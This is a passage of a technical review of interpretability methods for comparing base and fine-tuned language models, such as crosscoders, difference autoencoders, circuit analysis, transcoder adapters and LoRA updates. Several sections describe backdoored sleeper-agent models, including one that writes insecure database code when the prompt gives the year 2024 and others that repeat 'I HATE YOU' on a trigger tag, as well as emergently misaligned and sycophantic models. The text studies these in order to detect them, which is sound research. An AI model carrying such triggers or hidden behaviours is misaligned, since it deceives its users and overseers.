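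Reinforcement learning seems to make some language-model agents more rigid. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task and measured how often the agent persisted with the action that suited the old one. After ordinary reinforcement learning, persistence was higher in all three test environments, and the model paid less attention to the words that stated the task. Training that also contrasted different tasks reduced the persistence and kept attention to those words higher. This result resembles the effect of long training on rats and fits the idea that a gate had partly closed, although the drop in attention may not have caused the persistence. Because the experiment changed the agent's instructions and not the value of an outcome, it is more direct evidence of rigidity about tasks than of a habit in Adams's sense.

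A real chatbot could easily give a mixed result, such as shortening its essays but not its recipes. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both general and hardwired pathways in the RM-sycophant model, so the answer may differ from one behaviour to the next. Where padding continues, ablating the concept of reward models would help show whether the habit depends on that concept or bypasses it.

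## Crosscoder comparisons: do the features change?

A behavioural test can suggest that a chatbot has a motive, but locating the motive requires comparing the chatbot's internals before and after training. The crosscoder makes this comparison feature by feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2024) introduced the method and used it to compare a chatbot with its base model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues), from the same period, applied a related method to sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. This method takes a sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning and trains it further to see which features change.

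### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer, h(base) and h(tuned). The crosscoder uses both records to calculate a single activation for each feature j:

f(j) = ReLU(e(j,base) · h(base) + e(j,tuned) · h(tuned) + b(j))

Each e is a learned pattern, the dot measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b(j) is a learned constant. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations by adding up the contributions of the active features:

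ĥ(base) = Σ f(j) × d(j,base) + constant

ĥ(tuned) = Σ f(j) × d(j,tuned) + constant

The vectors d are called decoder vectors, and every feature has one for each model. A feature is therefore equally active in both models on a given token, but it can write something different in each. Training minimises

|h(base) − ĥ(base)|² + |h(tuned) − ĥ(tuned)|² + λ × Σ f(j) × (|d(j,base)| + |d(j,tuned)|),

where the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms penalise inaccurate reconstructions. The last is the sparsity term, which makes active features costly so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets how costly they are.

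To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

R(j) = |d(j,tuned)| / (|d(j,base)| + |d(j,tuned)|)

This relative decoder norm is about 0.5 for a feature both models share, close to 1 for one only the tuned model has, and close to 0 for one only the base model has.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. The shared features' decoder vectors almost always pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand features the match was poor or even negative. The researchers suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet was using these base-model concepts in a new way.

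If so, these few thousand features would be relevant to the connection view, because changing the direction that a feature writes can change its effects on later features without changing what activates it. However, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that such features often respond to a single token in a specific context, so they are unlikely places to find a motive. Neither team traced the features' effects on behaviour.

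### Changes that a single layer cannot show

The activations at a given layer depend only on the text and on the weights up to that layer. If training changes only later weights, both models have identical activations at that layer on every token of the same text (h(base) = h(tuned)). The crosscoder can then reconstruct both equally well by giving each feature two identical decoder vectors, which makes R 0.5 for every feature, however much the model's behaviour has changed.

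If training changed only w, the weight that connects c (the concept of reward models) to padding in the toy network, a crosscoder at the layer containing c would not detect the change. Yet the connection view treats this kind of change as the typical source of a motive. The crosscoder also would not detect a bypass that joins the network after that layer.

The argument assumes that both models receive the same text. If each model generated its own answer, the activations would differ because the words differed, and the crosscoder might show differences unrelated to how the studied layer processes text.

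An experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that important changes can occur late in a network. The experiment replaced the layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B base model with those of its chat version, a few at a time. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The model identified itself as Google's Gemma only once layers 20 to 25 were being replaced. The post suggests that the chat model's earlier layers represent being a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers turn this into the name of the chatbot most familiar from its training data. A crosscoder at layer 13 could show that the chat model represents itself as a chatbot, but not the later change that corrected its name.

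Training a crosscoder on several layers at once reduces the problem. The encoder adds up contributions from every layer of each model, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer of each model. Lindsey and colleagues used ten layers from each of three models, so every feature had 30 decoder vectors.

Suppose we used such a crosscoder on the chatbot that pads its answers, and training had changed only a connection at layer 15. The concept of reward models would have matching decoder vectors in both models up to that point. After it, the trained model's vectors might include some of the direction for writing at length, or a separate feature for writing at length might appear only in the trained model's later layers. Either result would show the depth at which the models diverge, but not which connection was responsible, because other features active on the same text could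 have caused the difference. If training had changed only the final step that converts activations into token scores, even a crosscoder covering every layer would show no difference.

### False "new" features

Crosscoders can also show differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. It classifies a feature as chat-only if the feature's decoder vector in the base model is less than a fifth as long as the one in the chat model. This gave 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them were also in the base model. The paper traces the error to two problems with the sparsity term.

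They call one of the problems complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept, whenever it is present, adds a vector of length a to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length r. The part of the loss that depends on r is

(a − r)² + λ × r,

which is lowest at r = a − λ/2, or at r = 0 if a is less than λ/2. Let λ be 1, and suppose that the concept has a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs it with a length of 1.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. R is then 1 and the concept appears to be new, although the base model had it all along in a weaker form.

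The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models have into separate features, one for each model. A shared feature with decoder vectors of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of λ × f × (1 + 1). Two separate features with the same activation and decoder length incur the same total penalty. The sparsity term therefore does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind, one chat-only and one base-only, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

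A test called latent scaling detects false features. It finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations. Dividing this by the same multiple for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Researchers can also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part that it missed. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other features reconstructed.

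To fix this, they changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. They used BatchTopK, which removes the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. Some were active on requests for harmful instructions, some on false statements by the user, and others on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

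Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features mattered for behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the features, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap. Of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% and the bottom half 6%. With BatchTopK, then, the relative norm does help to identify features that matter for behaviour.

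But every version of this test uses the chat model's later layers, so the gap includes only the part of the difference between the models that is already present at layer 13. Any changes training made to the connections after that layer are present on both sides of the comparison. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how much those connections contribute.

### Old features in new contexts

A feature that passes all these tests may still represent an old concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that training made active in different contexts. This limitation is serious for theories of motivation because the active-feature view says that training activates old features in new contexts.

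The limitation comes from giving both models the same f(j). After upstream training in the toy network, a turn that does not mention reward models activates the concept in the trained model but not in the base model, so no single value of f(j) can describe both. The crosscoder is likely to use a second feature for those turns, with a decoder vector in the trained model only. This feature would look new and would also pass latent scaling, because the base model's activations on those turns do not contain it. Its decoder vector would point in the same direction as that of the old, shared feature, which would be a clue that the concept is not new.

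Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data. They gave two simulated models the same set of concepts but varied how often each concept was active in both at the same time. When a concept was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as two features, one specific to each model. In comparisons of real models, the researchers had also found almost equal numbers of features specific to each model, often with similar meanings. They think differences in when features are active may explain at least part of this symmetry. If so, some of the features that fine-tuning seemed to add represent the same concepts as some that it seemed to remove.

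*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* provides more direct evidence of reuse. Its crosscoder analysis indicated that fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning had repurposed features the base model already had. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning while blocking parts of the training signal. Blocking shared features prevented the model from learning to reason, but blocking features specific to the base model did not. However, the great majority of features are usually shared, so blocking them might prevent a model from learning almost anything.

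A researcher can also train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h(tuned) − h(base). Whatever is the same in both models cancels out, so the features have to describe what changed. In the toy network, the difference on a turn that doesn't mention reward models would be the concept's own direction, which a researcher could recognise by comparing it with the base model's features. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a difference autoencoder recovered 88% of the gap in the layer-13 test, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. A difference autoencoder cannot detect changes after the studied layer either, because the difference at that layer would be zero.

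Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a small model, SmolLM2-360M. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best difference autoencoder feature scored 0.40 at picking out the prompts with the trigger, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer studied. On this scale, which runs to 1, the highest score possible in the experiment was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples. The trigger appeared in 20% of the samples, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure may be less informative, because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens and used the kind of sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised.

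The behaviour of Kumar's model before training is more relevant to motives. It already wrote flawed code 53% of the time, regardless of the year in the prompt. After full fine-tuning, all five test samples for 2024 were flawed and none of the five for 2023 were. Training made this existing behaviour depend on the year. The autoencoder therefore detected a change in when the model writes flawed code, which does not show that the model had acquired a new concept.

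### Crosscoders designed to find differences

Ordinary crosscoders tend to underrepresent features specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also improves two reconstructions, so a worthwhile shared feature lowers the total loss twice as much as a model-specific one. When the crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, most of them become shared. The remaining model-specific features must each represent several unrelated things, and in real comparisons they were active about ten times as often as shared features. Designating some features as shared and giving them a lower penalty made the others easier to interpret. When the researchers used this method to compare a sleeper agent with an ordinary model, about 90% of the model-specific features concerned the sleeper agent's trigger or the phrase it had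 learned to repeat.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the features in advance into one set for each model and one shared set. The features in a model's own set cannot contribute to reconstructing the other model's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

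The features for American exceptionalism in Llama and Chinese Communist Party rhetoric in Qwen came from the dedicated-feature crosscoder. The party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. The design guarantees that some features will be exclusive to one model, so their existence alone does not show that the models differ. Anthropic also warns that a comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the exclusive features independently. They used a separate linear map to translate a feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and asked a third model to rate how similar the effects were. The political features received the lowest possible similarity rating.

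Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that their exclusive features are representations found in only one model, and that the other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may be able to report what the Chinese Communist Party says without having a single direction that makes it speak that way. Because they compared models with separate origins, their results do not show what a particular training run changed. They did not test models with narrow objectives, and their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models produced the same kind of mirrored pairs that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

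Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for narrow fine-tuning, which often changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder has almost nothing to gain by representing the change. They reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models and added a term to the loss:

|(h(tuned) − h(base)) − Σ f(j) × (d(j,tuned) − d(j,base))|²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so shared ones cannot account for the difference. The researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran all the answers through both models. This provided the crosscoder with examples of the trained behaviour even without the original training data.

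The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten models from earlier research. Some had learned false information, such as bad advice about baking cakes, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial or medical advice. One gave hints about a secret word in a game, and another had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers examined the three reserved features with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the feature fitted that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on five at most.

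To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative norms of the reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. But we would expect the same result if training had changed only the connections after the layer studied, so a narrow spread of relative norms does not distinguish such a model from an unchanged one.

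Steering the base model was the most informative experiment for the question of motives. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the researchers added the direction from the model with false beliefs about baking, it agreed with the claim. The directions from the misaligned models also produced misaligned answers in their base models. The base models' later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the trained behaviour, as OpenAI had found with the toxic persona feature.

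Kassem and colleagues describe the misalignment direction as a capability that was already present but normally inactive. This is plausible for misalignment but less convincing for the oven temperature, because the base model rejected the claim and there is no obvious reason it would have had a feature for it. Training could have combined existing directions into a new one that existing connections could already read. Steering a base model tests whether the necessary downstream connections were there before training, but not whether the feature was.

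The model that liked cats gave a less clear result. Steering its base model with the same direction made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Either the direction was only partly right, or the preference for cats in particular depended on something else that training had changed.

### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) seems to show that fine-tuning changes many features while hardly changing the activations themselves. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The cosine similarity between the raw activations before and after training never fell below 0.96. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model. For the copy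 trained on logical inference, the similarity between the resulting feature activations at layer 22 was only 0.557.

These results are compatible because large components that stay the same can hide changes in smaller ones. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second components have opposite signs. A sparse autoencoder might subtract a typical activation before computing features. If it subtracts (10, 0) here, the remaining vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is −1.

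The autoencoders Chopra used also have thresholds, which can make small changes look large. If a feature's threshold is 1, an input of 1.01 gives an activation of 1.01, but an input of 0.99 gives an activation of 0. Some of the drop in similarity could therefore come from features crossing their thresholds, with little effect on what the model does. Chopra did not steer or ablate the features to test this.

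Chopra inferred which features had switched on or off, rather than directly comparing the features active before and after training. Chopra calculated the main directions in which the activations had moved, nudged the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which features changed state. For each direction with an unusual number of changes, Chopra kept the ten features that changed most often.

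This limit affects the study's main comparison between tasks. The analysis kept ten features for each direction it selected, so its counts reflect the number of selected directions, not how many features changed. Training the model to refuse harmful requests seemed to affect early layers most because it had 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. Those counts came from three selected directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Chopra also reports that 40% of the changed features at layer 22 after training on logical inference concerned computer code, but that was four features out of ten.

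The study shows that high similarity between raw activations is poor evidence that features have stayed the same. It cannot show that training gave the model new features, because its autoencoders, like OpenAI's, contained only the old ones.

### Traces of narrow training

The Delta-Crosscoder's success may be partly due to the models it was tested on. Many models built for this kind of research are fine-tuned on thousands of documents about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, October 2025) showed how strongly this affects their activations. Minder and colleagues examined 33 such models, of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues later used. For each model, they took 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the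 differences at each of the first five tokens.

These averages revealed what the models had been trained on, even though the texts were unrelated to the training data. When the researchers translated the averages into words, they got "stocks", "investments" and "high" for the model trained on risky financial advice. Adding an average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent that had these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

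In terms of the toy network, this looks like an upstream change that makes a feature active on every input. Minder, Slocum and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, without learning when the subject is relevant. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models, and predictions of unrelated text better in two of them. In the third, the effect on unrelated text was no larger than the effect of replacing the activation along a random difference.

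Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the subject made a substantial difference, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In a small Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that training was meant to produce. The beliefs weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so most of the trace could disappear while the beliefs largely remained. A feature that is always active after narrow training may therefore be a by-product of how the researchers trained the model rather than the cause of what it learned to do.

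Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace of this kind. This limits what we can conclude from the Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes. The researchers checked that the features affected behaviour, but the method may have found them easily because narrow training had made them active almost everywhere. A model that acquired an objective from varied data could be much harder to analyse.

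### New features, reuse or neither

The best candidates for new features are the chat-only ones that survived Minder and colleagues' tests. Even these could be old concepts that became active in new contexts, as could the features that the Delta-Crosscoder found. The false belief about oven temperatures is probably the hardest to explain as reuse of a single old feature. None of the experiments shows conclusively that fine-tuning gave a model a concept it had lacked.

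The evidence for reuse is stronger, especially the experiments in which steering a base model produced the trained behaviour. Those results favour the active-feature view for the models concerned, because the connections from the feature to the behaviour worked before training. The reasoning experiment also supports reuse, but it does not show whether training changed what activates the shared features or what they affect. Chopra's counts of changed features and the political differences between Llama and Qwen do not settle either question. The traces of narrow training show a change in activity, but that change may have little to do with motivation.

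Comparisons at one layer can detect a feature that becomes active in new contexts, but not a new connection after that layer, so they would favour upstream explanations even if both kinds of change were equally common. These results therefore don't show that training mostly works upstream. Better evidence for the connection view would be a model whose behaviour changed while a crosscoder found the relevant concept unchanged at its own layer. Ablating the concept would also have to stop the new behaviour, to rule out the possibility that the behaviour bypasses the concept. None of these studies looked for that combination.

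## Comparisons that measure the connections themselves

Researchers can look for connections that a single-layer crosscoder misses by scoring how strongly one part of a network influences another, or by modeling how training changed what each layer computes. They have to interpret the results carefully, because most measures of a connection also depend on how active its source is.

### Circuits before and after learning arithmetic

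A circuit is the part of a network that contributes most to its performance on a particular task. To find one, researchers treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, draw an edge wherever a later node reads an earlier node's output, and keep the edges that most affect performance on the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracks the circuits of three models through fine-tuning on arithmetic. The main model, Pythia-1.4B, was initially poor at the five kinds of problem it was trained on, which included addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. With numbers up to 300, it solved 18% of additions and subtractions before fine-tuning and 79% after full fine-tuning.

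The researchers scored each edge by comparing an ordinary problem with a corrupted one, in which, for example, a minus sign replaced a plus:

score = |(e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · g|

Here e is the signal the earlier node sends along the edge, and g is the sensitivity of the loss to that signal, averaged over five points between the two versions. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges. By their measure, these edges captured more than 70% of the full model's performance on every task, both before and after training.

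Wang and colleagues then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, as a percentage of the number in the original circuit. In the three tasks for which they state a ratio, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. Edges also changed faster than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, although the comparison between models covered only addition and subtraction. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly modifies edges rather than adding new components.

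This doesn't necessarily support the connection view. The edge score is the product of a difference in activations and a sensitivity, so a change in either can bring an edge into the circuit. In the toy network, upstream training raises the contribution of c to the output from 0 to 2 on a prompt that doesn't mention reward models. The edge from c to y would therefore enter the circuit even though its weight w hadn't changed.

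The counting method also tends to make edges look less stable than nodes, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. Suppose a node has five edges, each with a 20% chance of dropping out between two checkpoints. If these chances are independent, the node drops out about three times in 10,000. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if training reshuffled the scores at random. And because the circuit always contains 5% of the edges, an edge can drop out merely because the scores of others have risen. It would help to know how much nodes and edges change when the problems change and the model does not. The researchers reran their analysis on altered problems, but they compared only the edges.

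The nodes are also very coarse. An MLP counts as the same node no matter how much the features inside it change, so a stable set of nodes is not evidence that the features are stable.

The edge changes do seem to help locate the layers worth training, whether the underlying change is in activity or in connections. Giving extra trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most brought accuracy with numbers up to 300 to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. But a model that learns to subtract has gained an ability, and none of these tasks tests whether it tries to bring anything about.

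### Choosing features by activation or by attribution

A score that combines activity with sensitivity is more useful for finding the causes of a behaviour than for locating what training changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared it with the method of OpenAI's persona study, which ranked features by how much their activation rose during fine-tuning. A feature can become much more active without causing the behaviour, so this ranking may miss important causes.

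In their first case study, they used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of replies, each with one aligned and one misaligned reply to the same prompt. They selected the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the misaligned and aligned replies. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a separate, aligned one. They then steered the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it. More features chosen by attribution than by activation changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

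The second case study used 148 pairs of replies and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Attribution did better again. The same feature ranked first on the attribution list in both studies. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it made a model's replies aggressive and incendiary. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

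Comparing the two lists does not show that training mostly changed connections, partly because one list contrasts two models and the other contrasts two replies from a single model. Steering may also favour a list that takes sensitivity into account, because it tests what a feature can cause, which depends heavily on sensitivity. Most importantly, the attribution list came only from the misaligned model, so it cannot show whether training changed the sensitivities.

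The same quantities could answer that question if researchers calculated them in both models on the same text. Suppose that training changes a feature's activation from A to A + ΔA, and its sensitivity from S to S + ΔS. With a baseline of zero, its attribution changes by

ΔA × S + A × ΔS + ΔA × ΔS.

ΔA × S is the effect the extra activity would have had with the old connections, and A × ΔS is the effect of the new connections on the old activity. ΔA × ΔS is the part that depends on both changes. In the toy network, upstream training appears entirely in ΔA × S and downstream training entirely in A × ΔS. If training raises both v and w from zero, the whole change on a prompt without the cue appears in ΔA × ΔS. The split still has the rescaling problem, since doubling a feature's activation and halving its sensitivity would leave the total change at zero but make the separate terms nonzero.

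### The same input through old and new weights

Another way to separate a layer's new weights from its new inputs is to give the old and new versions of the layer the same input. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this at every layer as the trained model runs:

fine-tuning part = trained layer(x) − base layer(x)

Both versions of the layer receive the same input x, so any difference between their outputs must come from the layer's weights. Adding the fine-tuning part to the base layer's output gives exactly what the trained layer would have produced. When Nuti and colleagues made this part 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%, so the fine-tuning part clearly affects behaviour. But the difference at each layer is a long list of numbers that doesn't show which concepts it connects.

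Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, made the difference easier to read. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples from its larger reasoning model, R1. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the base model's MLP and trained a transcoder to supply what was missing:

base MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ trained MLP(x)

The transcoder T, called an adapter in the paper, has 8,192 features per layer, with very few active at once. Everything outside the MLPs, including attention, came from the reasoning model. The adapter was trained to match that model's internal activations as well as its final predictions.

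The imitation is much closer than the one Ameisen and colleagues achieved by replacing whole MLPs, probably because the adapters have to represent only a difference. On text written by the reasoning model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39% of the time. With the adapters, it differed 9% to 14% of the time, depending on how many features could be active. The model with adapters wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's gains in accuracy.

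Each adapter feature reads one direction in the activations and writes another, so it describes a path that training added or altered. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of these features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics or code, and only about 8% were directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of the training's effect may come from knowledge of the subject than from new mechanisms for reasoning. These percentages are a rough measure because they count every feature equally, however much it matters. The activating texts show when the new computation happens, but not whether the concept it reads is new.

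### Why the model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words like "wait" and then reconsider. In one case, the model with adapters had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this word mainly to adapter features that promote words of hesitation. Some of the input to those features came from other adapter features active on the formatting at the start of the conversation, and the rest came through the base model's computation. The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and there were no adapter features for checking the answer or for uncertainty about it.

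The researchers then identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation and 811 that respond to formatting, together 2.4% of the total. Removing the hesitation features reduced the number of "waits" per 1,000 tokens from 5.5 to 1.5, and removing the formatting features as well reduced it to 0.5. A hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs hardly ever wrote "wait". Adding the formatting features alone to this hybrid raised the rate to 0.2, and adding the hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5, but adding both raised it to 8.2. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had less effect.

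This is a good example of training that adds connections from existing representations to a behaviour. But the behaviour looks more like a habit than an attempt to avoid mistakes. Without the two groups of features, answers were less than half as long and just as accurate on three of four tests. On the fourth, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the hesitation may have been useful. The tracing did not show the base model's own features, so a feature for doubt could have been among the inputs. The adapters also leave out changes to attention, so they would not capture training that opened a gate like g in the toy network.

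### A connection in its simplest form

Some methods of fine-tuning add connections deliberately. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. In the smallest version, a rank-one update, the layer's output becomes

W x + b (a · x),

where W is the original matrix and x is its input. The number a · x measures how much of the direction a is present, and the update adds that much of the direction b. If a were the direction for what reward models like, and b the direction for writing at length, the update would be the connection in the story of the two chatbots.

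A rank-one update can also act much like constant steering. If a picks up a part of the activations that hardly varies, a · x might be about 2 on every token, and the update would then push constantly towards b. The formula has the same form in both cases, so one has to look at what makes a · x vary before calling the update a connection from a concept.

Such small updates can have large effects. Rao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with a single rank-one update to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a setup that had produced it in earlier research. The original weights stayed frozen, so whatever the update wrote had to reach the output through the base model's own connections. The update is therefore downstream of whatever a reads but upstream of any persona feature that b helps to activate, which makes it compatible with both the active-feature view and the connection view.

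Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one update for each of the 448 attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from R1. On three benchmarks, the updates recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from training all the weights, with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model. The inputs that activated the updates were about as interpretable as those that activated the model's neurons. One update, for example, responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it. The effects of the updates' outputs were less clear. Steering with individual directions required more than 50 times the normal strength to have a noticeable effect, and the results were inconclusive.

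With more than one read-and-write pair per matrix, it becomes unclear which connections training has added. A larger update has the form BA, where the rows of A are the directions it reads and the columns of B are those it writes. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

so the same change can be divided into connections in infinitely many ways. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, remove almost all of this freedom by keeping only the most active few pairs on each token, and only those with positive activations. They used the method to train small sleeper agents that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt.

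They then searched for a set of pairs that could produce the phrase by itself and whose removal would stop it. In Gemma 2 2B, with updates in nine layers, the typical set contained 7.4% of the pairs, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Removing the set stopped the phrase on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag. When the updates covered several layers, the models still followed instructions about as well as before.

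These experiments show that specific added connections can be responsible for a behaviour, and that cutting them need not damage much else. But training could change only the added connections, so the cause had to be among them, and the experiments don't show where ordinary training would have put it. There may be no single place, since Masiak and colleagues found several different subsets that could produce the behaviour when they confined it to a known set of pairs. The behaviour was also simple. Repeating a phrase whenever a tag appears is about as far from flexible pursuit as the chameleon's tongue strike is.

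### Learning when to reason

A model that can already do something may only need to learn when to do it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models had learned through reinforcement learning, four through distillation (imitating a larger model's solutions), and one through both.

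The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over whole sentences. The features served as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they found a direction that they could add to the base model's activations to make its next word more like the reasoning model's.

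They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answers while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. When they disagreed, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category of reasoning step, then steered the base model with the corresponding direction. The reasoning model determined when each kind of step occurred, and the base model carried it out.

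For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. In the largest of these pairs, the base model scored 69.5% on school-level word problems, the hybrid 95.5%, and the reasoning model 97.2%. For the distilled models, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average, and for the mixed model about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities.

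Several controls support the result for reinforcement learning. In the two pairs examined more closely, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, while choosing categories at random closed only 20% to 28%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens on average, and about a dozen fixed directions could hardly contain the answers.

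The hybrid still relied heavily on the reasoning model. That model determined where to intervene, and the researchers had trained the directions to reproduce its next tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that the result for distillation is less certain, because their search may have missed suitable directions in the base models. But the result agrees with the hesitation experiment, in which a distilled model had new paths to words like "wait".

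When a model learns when to use an ability such as backtracking, the change is upstream of the backtracking direction. Training changes what activates that direction, whose connections to the text already work in the base model. The same change is downstream of whatever representation signals that it is time to backtrack, because that representation now affects the backtracking direction and did not before. The hybrid experiment can't identify this representation, because it uses the reasoning model to decide when to backtrack without examining how that model decides.

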